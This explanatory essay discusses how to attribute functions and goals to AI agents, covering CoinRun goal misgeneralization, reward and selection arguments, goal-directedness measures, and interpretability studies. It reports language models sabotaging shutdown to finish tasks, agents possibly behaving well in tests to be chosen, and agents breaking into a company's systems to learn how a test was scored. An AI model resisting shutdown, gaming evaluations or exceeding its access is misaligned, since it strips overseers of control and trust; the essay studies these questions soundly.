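If training keeps what works, the behaviours it keeps might have functions in the same sense as a chameleon's display. A 2022 experiment helps to test this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally still ran to the end of the level, often without collecting it.

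The designers wanted the agents to get the coin, and the game rewarded them for touching it. But training retained a habit of running to the end. Nobody could have distinguished this habit from pursuing the coin by watching the agents in training, because running to the end always led to the coin.

If a machine's function is whatever its designers intended, the habit of running right is for getting the coin. On Garson's theory, something can acquire a function by outlasting its rivals because of an effect it has. This gives the same answer without mentioning designers. Training strengthened the habit because running right led to the coin, and reaching the end would have earned nothing if the coin had not been there. So an agent that runs past the coin is failing to do what its habit is for, like an insect that lays its eggs on a shiny car bonnet.

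What engineers intend can also differ from what training rewards. Rahwan and colleagues mention social media sites whose algorithms maximise engagement, which can spread fake news. Suppose engineers want a news feed to keep readers well informed, but train it on how long people stay. A feed full of gripping rumours fails by the engineers' standard, but on Garson's theory it is performing its function, because training retained the behaviour for holding people's attention. Someone who says that the feed "isn't working" should therefore say which standard they mean.

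Garson's theory is difficult to apply to networks because it requires a population whose members compete to persist, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights instead of keeping some and discarding others. The competitors would have to be behaviours, or the computations behind them. These are easy to list in Cross learning, but in a large network nobody knows exactly where one computation stops and another begins. Millikan's theory avoids the problem, because on her account a product can derive its function from whatever made it. If engineers built the training procedure to produce agents that get coins, then getting coins is a function of the agent, however its weights are organised.

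### Why the rewards do not reveal the goal

We can know a habit's function (training favoured it because it led to the coin) without knowing the agent's goal, or whether it has one. An agent that sought the coin, one that sought the end of the level and one that simply kept moving right would all have earned much the same rewards in training, so the rewards gave no basis for selecting one over the others.

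Langosco and colleagues found that the failure was much rarer when they moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels. Moving the coin distinguishes seeking the coin from running to the end of the level, but it doesn't rule out every other goal. An agent might be seeking any round yellow object, and nobody would notice until a level contained one that wasn't a coin.

In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so picking up a key always helped. In test levels with plenty of keys and few chests, the agents tended to collect keys they didn't need. They had come to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward in training, even when extra keys earned them nothing.

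Something other than the rewards must have determined what the CoinRun agents learnt. Moving right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin, and Saphra notes that networks tend to pick up simple solutions first. A fuller history would therefore include the network's layout, its starting weights and the order of its experiences. A record of every adjustment would give the final weights exactly, but it would contain many thousands of steps, each involving a huge number of weights, and someone would still have to work out what the resulting network does.

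### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued against the common claim that an agent trained on reward "wants" reward. In his view, reward is a signal that causes training to change the agent's weights. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not refer to reward. For example, an agent trained to collect coins may learn to head for things that look like coins without wanting reward.

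Similarly, natural selection favoured chameleons that left more offspring, but a male facing a rival is responding to that rival, not trying to maximise his number of descendants.

Turner also argued that an agent would not come to pursue reward just because doing so would earn a lot of it. An agent might earn an enormous reward by taking control of the computer that records its score. But training strengthens only what the agent has done, so if it never tries to take control, that reward has no effect on it. Turner expected that capable agents might care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive.

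The argument shows that an agent won't automatically pursue reward, but it may still be likely to. An agent that understands how people train it and faces thousands of different tasks could work out what each task's scoring program will reward and do that. It would then score well on all of them, including those where the program rewards something the designers did not want. It could start getting more reward than its rivals without seizing control of any computer, and training might then strengthen its habit of working out what gets rewarded.

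Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat an agent as containing "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. To predict an agent's motives, we should therefore ask which motives would produce the behaviour that training selects.

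Very different motives pass this test. An agent could seek reward for its own sake. It could have some long-term aim and behave well in training only to survive it and gain influence later. Or it could have a jumble of narrower motives that together happen to earn high rewards. An agent that wants exactly what its designers want is at a disadvantage wherever the reward departs from their wishes.

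One objection is that the model doesn't solve the CoinRun problem. If several motives produce the same behaviour in training, we can't predict from selection on behaviour alone which one the agent will have. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this, and say that a prediction also needs assumptions about which patterns are likely to arise in the first place, for instance because they are simpler. The prediction then depends largely on those assumptions, which are hard to test.

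The model also has the same difficulty as Garson's theory, because it treats patterns as separate competitors when a network may have no clear divisions between them. Even if the fittest motive is well defined, gradient descent may never reach it, because it improves whatever the network already has. An agent could therefore keep a fairly successful set of habits from early in training. The model is more useful for listing the motives that training would not remove than for identifying which of them an agent has.

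### Natural selection or domestication

Some theorists hope to find results that hold for every kind of selection. *Selection Theorems*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses what sorts of agent natural selection, training and economic profitability would all favour. For example, an agent whose choices let others drain its resources for nothing in return should do badly under all three. In the comments, the post's author says that the existing theorems fit humans poorly because they contain hidden assumptions that are too strong.

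Agents are also selected after training, in ways that differ importantly from natural selection. Companies choose which agents to release and build on, and customers choose which to pay for. Rahwan and colleagues describe how a profitable trading program can spread when its developers change jobs or rivals work out what it does. Improvements also spread far faster than in animals. A chameleon passes a useful mutation only to its offspring, but a software update can copy an improvement in one driverless car to millions of others at once.

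In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this process is natural selection and will tend to produce selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that he relies on Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. AI systems meet all three. Natural selection usually favours animals that protect themselves and compete for resources, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies to favour AI systems that do the same.

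Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions too. Many breeds are nevertheless meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. Whether selection produces selfishness therefore depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for, which the conditions don't specify. Boudry and Friederich call current AI development a kind of domestication, because people decide which systems to develop and release. They add that a domesticated system need not be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

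Hendrycks's best response is that competition can override what any single company wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer under competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for accidents. Security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

That example is reassuring only where customers themselves are in danger and can see it. Rahwan and colleagues point out that, without regulation, buyers may avoid driverless cars that don't put their passengers first. Market selection could then favour cars more dangerous to pedestrians. Such cars would not be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, and people would still control the cars' reproduction, but the outcome could be one that hardly anybody would have chosen.

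Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. An agent that understood how developers choose between systems might behave well during tests to be chosen. Boudry and Friederich object that such an agent must already be somewhat selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness arose. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selfishness to build up over many generations of AI systems. But it does not rule out that training could produce such an agent within a single generation, as the behavioural selection model allows. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because they would not involve natural selection.

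AI systems would "go feral" if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection would then favour the systems best at surviving and spreading, and that these would probably resist attempts to switch them off. But they doubt that highly intelligent systems would leave their future to blind selection, since such systems could design their own successors.

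## Explaining an artificial agent by its goals

We can often predict what an agent will do without knowing anything about its training or its weights, by asking what it is trying to achieve. Dennett's intentional stance is a way of doing this, and it is one of three stances he distinguished. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a post about how people explain AI systems, describes them roughly as follows:

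- From the *physical stance*, we explain a system by its parts and how they interact with one another and the surroundings.
- From the *design stance*, we explain it by its function, or by what somebody made it to do.
- From the *intentional stance*, we explain it by its beliefs, desires and reasoning.

One can take any of the three stances towards AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that one of its networks plays well even without searching ahead. From the physical stance, we would work through the network's arithmetic for the current position, which gives the exact move but takes a huge number of calculations. From the design stance, we would expect good moves because engineers trained the network to make them. From the intentional stance, we would say that it wants to win, so if only one move saves a threatened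 group of stones, it will probably play that move. A go player can make this prediction in seconds, even for a position nobody has seen before.

The design stance, unlike the intentional stance, assumes that a system works as its makers intended. The makers of the CoinRun agents would have expected them to go to the coin wherever it was. Someone who had guessed that the agents were trying to reach the end of the level would have predicted their behaviour better.

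As with a chameleon's colour changes, knowing the goal helps us predict behaviour in new circumstances but is little help in predicting failures. To know which positions the go network will misjudge, we would have to study the network itself or the games it loses.

For some systems the intentional stance adds nothing. It is simpler to say that a thermometer's function is to show the temperature than to say that it wants to show the right temperature. The post also warns against treating one stance as the only legitimate one. "GPT is just a text predictor" correctly describes what GPT models were originally trained to do, but the word "just" suggests that no other explanation could be useful. The post describes it as helpful to attribute beliefs, but not goals, to language models that have had only this original training.

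### How people explain self-driving cars

People readily take the intentional stance towards machines. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked 54 people to watch short driving scenarios, 14 in all, and explain what one of the vehicles did. Depending on the prompt, participants explained what had influenced the car, why it had acted as it did to reach its goal, or what changes to the scenario would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

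The raters thought explanations by purpose were significantly better than explanations by what would have changed the outcome. The best predictor of how good and trustworthy they found an explanation was how much it seemed to refer to a purpose. People referred to mental states equally often whether they thought the car was driving itself or a human was driving it.

Earlier studies had found that people liked explanations of the form "if this had been different, the result would have been different". In one study, an algorithm judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and participants preferred "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" to a statement of the cause. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that such explanations suit simple rules better than a complex system that people see as an agent. Their own prompt may have contributed to the low ratings, because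 in it they asked for changes to the surroundings. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" leaves out the car's purpose, which "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" implies.

The ratings show which explanations people find satisfying, not which are true. The participants saw only the traffic, so a car that stopped to avoid pedestrians would have looked the same to them as one that happened to break down in front of a crossing. To find out whether a system really has a goal, or whether it is at least useful to say so, researchers need a test that the system can fail.

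### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues treat the question as a choice between two descriptions. A *device* has a fixed response to each situation, and an *agent* acts to achieve some goal. The observer works out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each description, and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If both descriptions seemed equally likely beforehand, the result is:

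probability of an agent = P(behaviour if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

Suppose a particular path through a maze has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the system is an agent and 1 in 9,000 if it is a device. The probability that it is an agent is then 90 per cent.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. An agent would head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes, while a device would respond only to what was in front of it and its own last move. Those two inputs can combine in 24 ways, and the triangle has four possible moves, so there are more than 100 trillion different devices. Almost any path fits at least one of them, but the device description has to spread its probability over all of them, so each gets little. Some paths were more probably an agent's, and others a device's. A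 triangle that switched from heading for one balloon to another could still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

The answer depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. If the triangle had been heading for an unmarked corner, none of the four goals would have predicted its path well, and it might have looked like a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

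Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two other criticisms. If a system makes only a single choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that citing a goal can't simplify the description. And a test based only on what a system does can't distinguish a goal from an accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as an agent trying to stop it would.

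### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not behave differently if somebody widened the pipe, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1), or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time. Suppose experimenters then start putting the cheese on the left most of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it was going right in order to get cheese, it should start going left.

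They could also leave the cheese where it was and change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. Choosing left would then get the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time, so one that wants cheese should again switch. This is a better test, because a mouse that simply heads towards the smell of cheese would keep choosing right.

The definition lets researchers apply Wright's analysis of "in order to" experimentally, by changing what a behaviour causes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

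By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most agents trained by reward. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, and the network usually can't adapt to new consequences of its actions. The CoinRun agents fit this description, because producing agents without the habit of running right took different training.

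Agents built on language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually fixed too, but they can change their behaviour in response to what they read. If such an agent reads that a button now deletes a file instead of saving it, it may stop pressing the button without being retrained. It would then pass the test by itself, at least for changes that somebody can describe to it.

### How much a goal improves prediction

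Both of these definitions divide systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It defines a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices better by supposing that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. The system may make mistakes in pursuing the goal. If it is, say, 90 per cent successful, we suppose that its choices are as random as that level of success allows, so that we assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

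Consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options and takes the one that serves the goal nine times in ten. We score a prediction by the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The average score for the goal-based prediction is:

(0.9 × ln 0.9) + (0.1 × ln 0.1) = −0.095 − 0.230 = −0.325

Random guessing gives each option a probability of one half, so it always scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 *nats* (units of information based on natural logarithms) per choice. Over ten choices, the advantage adds up to about 3.7 nats, so a record of nine goal-serving choices and one mistake is about 40 times as probable under the goal-based prediction as under random guessing.

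| How often the system takes the goal-serving option | Gain per choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 nats |
| 80% | 0.19 nats |
| 90% | 0.37 nats |
| 100% | 0.69 nats |
| 10% | 0.37 nats |

The system in the last row nearly always avoids the goal. MacDermott and colleagues still count it as equally goal-directed, because someone who almost always avoids cheese is not choosing at random either. They note that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

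A goal with a high score predicts the agent's behaviour better than chance, but another goal may predict it just as well or better. In the CoinRun training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would have scored almost the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that keep predicting well when circumstances change, but leave this for later work.

The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher measures. A system with completely fixed responses would get the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it produces would tell us little. A system may also get a low score because nobody thought to measure the goal it was pursuing.

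Means are also hard to distinguish from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect some final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will seem at least as strongly directed at the intermediate outcome as at the final one. For example, an agent trying to bring something about next week will also seem to have goals for tomorrow. This makes it hard to tell whether an agent values its own survival as an end, because staying switched on is a means to almost any other goal.

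### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They ask what it means to say the mouse's goal is to eat the cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, want it now or later, or just want to stop being hungry. We can always describe a goal in finer detail, and the mouse's path through the maze will fit many of the descriptions equally well.

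They also object that the usual methods assume a single agent. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and one of them moves away from it. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, we need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects it to do. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible choices. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

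The objection about detail is correct, but it is less serious than it may seem. An experimenter can replace the piece of cheese with another, or feed the mouse first, and see what the mouse does. Such tests will never exclude every alternative description of the goal, but they can exclude the ones that matter for a particular prediction. A company that wants to know whether an agent will delete its customers' files doesn't need to settle every question about the agent's goals. The problem of several agents is more serious in practice, because companies increasingly use many agents together.

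### Tests of language models

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

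In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. The researchers estimated the model's ability from a separate task in which it only had to measure. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, and the model measures well enough to build an 18-centimetre tower. If it builds a 17-centimetre tower, its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measured badly but made full use of what ability it had would score 1, even if its tower was shorter.

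Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which now have successors. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro once wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Adding "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

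The models kept roughly the same ranking across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But a low score may not mean a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. If so, a model that stops measuring early may be putting brevity ahead of the tower, and the test measured only how well it pursued the goal in the instructions.

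Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and told it to reach a certain square. The model did worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls. But rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to how well it did. An agent that had only a habit of going right, like the one in CoinRun, would have done worse after these changes.

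Then the researchers added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

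We can therefore predict most of what the model did by assuming it was trying to reach the goal square, but not its attraction to useless keys. Perhaps it was attracted to them because keys were usually useful in the text it was trained on, which we couldn't learn from the goal in its instructions. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal workings, because they think we can't determine from behaviour alone how an agent represents and pursues its goals.

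### Did language models resist being shut down?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some language models had interfered with an attempt to shut them down. Its researchers gave each model a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the model that its next request for a problem would shut down its computer. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. Some people took this as a sign of a drive for self-preservation.

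Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of networks, suspected a simpler cause. The models had instructions to finish the maths and a message that would stop them finishing it, and it may have been unclear which took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed one condition after another, running each version 1,000 times.

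| Condition | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

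Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early, so the 7 per cent does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against self-preservation as an end in itself. If survival had been the model's main goal, it should have resisted more when it faced permanent deletion, and finishing some maths should not have made it accept being switched off. The results and the model's written reasoning both fit the explanation that it resisted in order to finish its task. When it was told in advance to comply and didn't, its reasoning always mentioned completing the task or not losing its progress.

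The rise from 84 to 100 per cent is harder to interpret, because the clearer instructions both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep requesting problems. The team had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clarifying how to comply.

In 89 per cent of the failures that followed an advance warning, the model also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If it did not believe the threat of deletion, its calm acceptance is weaker evidence of what it would do if the threat were real.

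The same clear instructions removed the resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. Palisade's post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that its own clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but often did not remove it, even when they said that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and also found it less effective. Its researchers take this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. But the word "ambiguity" does not describe such cases well, because it is hard to see what was unclear about that instruction.

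Palisade's researchers later published a larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete the task, but the models differed greatly. They were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer's standing instructions normally go. One would expect the opposite if they gave the developer's instructions more weight.

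*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future models will resist when doing so would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. It argues that the results for twelve of the thirteen models could mostly count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Commenters on the Google DeepMind post drew different conclusions from the experiments. One argued that the model had still worked out that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal, and had merely given explicit instructions more weight. This commenter added that a more capable agent would make the same inference about many other goals, and that nobody can write an instruction in advance against every harmful means to an end. Another replied that recognising that shutdown would prevent it from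 finishing one task is different from having a general tendency to stay switched on, and that the experiments gave no reason to think the model had such a tendency. Both accepted that the model was trying to finish its task, but they disagreed about whether to expect the same reasoning in other situations. Settling that would require tests with other tasks.

### The lesson from ape-language research

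In the 1970s, psychologists tried to teach language to chimpanzees and other apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, and some people thought she had invented a name for it. She might equally have been pointing out water and then a bird. In 1979 Herbert Terrace, who had raised and taught a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded from video recordings that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts.

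In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that research on AI "scheming" is repeating the mistakes of that period. By scheming they mean secretly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They warn that researchers too readily attribute human traits to AI systems, rely on anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence.

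Summerfield and colleagues discuss the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to him that it was blind. Few people who repeat the story mention that a researcher had suggested the website and operated it on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise studies without control conditions. A language model's output is partly random, so some bad behaviour will turn up in any large set of trials, and its occurrence alone does not show that the model planned it.

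Researchers who do such experiments can accept much of this and still defend some of their work. If a developer claims that a model never threatens anyone, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, even without a control condition. But a counterexample from an artificial scenario is very little evidence of how likely the model is to threaten people in normal use. Similarly, Palisade's first shutdown results established that resistance could happen, but researchers had to compare conditions to learn what it depended on.

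The two sides disagree more sharply about language such as "the model wants" or "the model understands". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Defenders reply that the comparison supports talk of beliefs and desires, as long as we attribute them to the character. Users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so knowing what that character tends to do is useful. Defenders add that deception cannot be defined without mentioning beliefs, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something that one does not believe oneself.

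This defence of the vocabulary is reasonable, but it makes the evidence harder to obtain. A goal that belongs to a character should predict behaviour wherever the model plays that character, but may predict nothing when the model plays another. An experimenter who has written an elaborate story around the test has to show that the goal didn't come from the story.

Early mistakes about apes also did not mean there was nothing to find. Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* reports a recent study suggesting that Kanzi, a bonobo who learnt to communicate using a symbol keyboard, may have understood pretend actions.

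### What would show an agent's motive

Claims about motives now also appear in accounts of real incidents. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test of their hacking abilities. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

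The agents' messages to one another while they worked are evidence for such a judgement, but people and machines can both give reasons for their actions that aren't the real ones. A stronger test would repeat the situation in a sealed copy and change what the agents stood to gain. If they wanted to understand the scoring, giving them a full description of it at the start should remove most of their interest in breaking in, while giving them the answers should make less difference. If they wanted the answers, the opposite should happen.

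Even a clear result would not show why the agents wanted to understand the scoring. They might have wanted a higher score, or a better idea of what their instructions meant. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter could tell some of the agents that nobody would record their score, and see whether they still tried to find out how the scoring worked.

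## Explaining an artificial agent by its internal workings

Tests of behaviour can leave several goals possible, as they did for the CoinRun agents, which might have been seeking the coin or just the end of the level. Researchers can also look inside the network, where they can read every number, change any one of them and run the same situation again with nothing else altered. Searching for a network's mechanisms in this way is called mechanistic interpretability. It gives researchers an advantage over biologists, since nobody has held the crystals still in a live chameleon.

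### What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four requirements for a mechanistic explanation of a neural network. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger software around it. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, give the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and make predictions that could prove false.

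"The heart exists to pump blood" is not a mechanistic explanation, because it gives a purpose but leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that do the pumping. "The agent went right in order to get the coin" fails for the same reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations "telic". They consider them a different kind of explanation, but not worthless.

A complete record of the arithmetic the network did on a particular input is always available as a causal explanation, but it is too detailed to be helpful, like a list of every collision between air molecules and a thermometer. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description of what groups of numbers represent. They mostly study *activations*, the numbers the network calculates on the way from input to output. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input.

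Two programs can reach the same answers by different steps, so a good description must do more than predict the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it should also match the activations at each stage.

### The basic test

Researchers test a guess about what some activations stand for by changing them and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might have worked out the state first.

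The researchers found activity that seemed to stand for Texas. They replaced it with activity for California, which they had recorded while the model answered the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must have been using the state. But the researchers also found signs of a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. Their test shows that a step contributes to the answer, but it doesn't rule out other routes.

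Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations *represent* something. The activations must carry information about it, and the network must use that information. The activations must also be able to misrepresent it, meaning that a researcher should be able to change them so that the network acts as if the thing were present when it isn't.

### The maze and the cheese

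In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues applied this kind of test to an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiment, had trained the agent on mazes with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

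The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two routes. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted its choice correctly 71.4 per cent of the time, while a statistical model using three distances in the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped to predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to the cheese. This is odd for an agent planning a route, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away.

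They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They looked at pictures of these grids and picked out eleven channels that had high values where the cheese was.

To check what the channels did, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should often change the agent's move when it is not. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. Even channels that carried only the cheese's location would not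 change the move every time, since cheese in a new place may still lie in the same direction. The results therefore suggest that the channels mainly carry the location of the cheese, but also carry something else.

Next, the researchers gave a high value to a single activation, out of 32,768, at a spot they chose. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels slightly raised the average probability per step of heading straight for the chosen square, from 0.647 to 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

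The eleven channels meet Harding's three conditions for representing the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues go further and say they found representations of the agent's *goal*. Whether they did depends on whether the edit changed the agent's goal or only its reading of where the cheese is. You can make a thermostat turn the heating off by turning down the dial, which changes its target, or by warming its thermometer, which changes only its reading of the room. Editing the channels seems more like warming the thermometer.

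Two of the study's results support this. After an edit, the agent sometimes ignored the chosen spot, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. If the channels marked where the agent was going, that should seldom happen. The researchers also recorded how activations differed with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted this difference, the agent became much less likely to take the route to the cheese and often behaved as if there were no cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to take that route. If the difference measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should have had the opposite effect to subtracting it.

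So the researchers found a state that the rest of the network uses to locate the cheese. Something elsewhere in the network makes the agent approach the cheese or pass it by, and it may not be in any one place. Just as no cell in a chameleon contains the aim of threatening a rival, the agent's goal may consist in how the whole network turns the location of the cheese into moves.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

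A rhyme is different because the thing represented does not exist yet. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one word at a time, and Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that it wrote poetry without much forethought until it needed the rhyme.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which each respond to one recognisable idea, such as rabbits. They traced how the features affected one another in the substitute, then tested the result by making changes in the original model.

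Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for sounds that rhyme with "it" were active. They activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the last word and of "like", which leads up to it.

Next, the researchers suppressed some of these features. They report what happened without "rabbit", and TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* adds the result for the rhyming sound:

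| Change | How the second line ended |
|---|---|
| None | "rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "habit" |
| Suppress the rhyming sound | "jaguar" |

The researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases. It usually changed more of the line than the last word. A line about a reader's books that had read "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might" became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". When they tested the edit at different points in a poem, it worked only at the line break.

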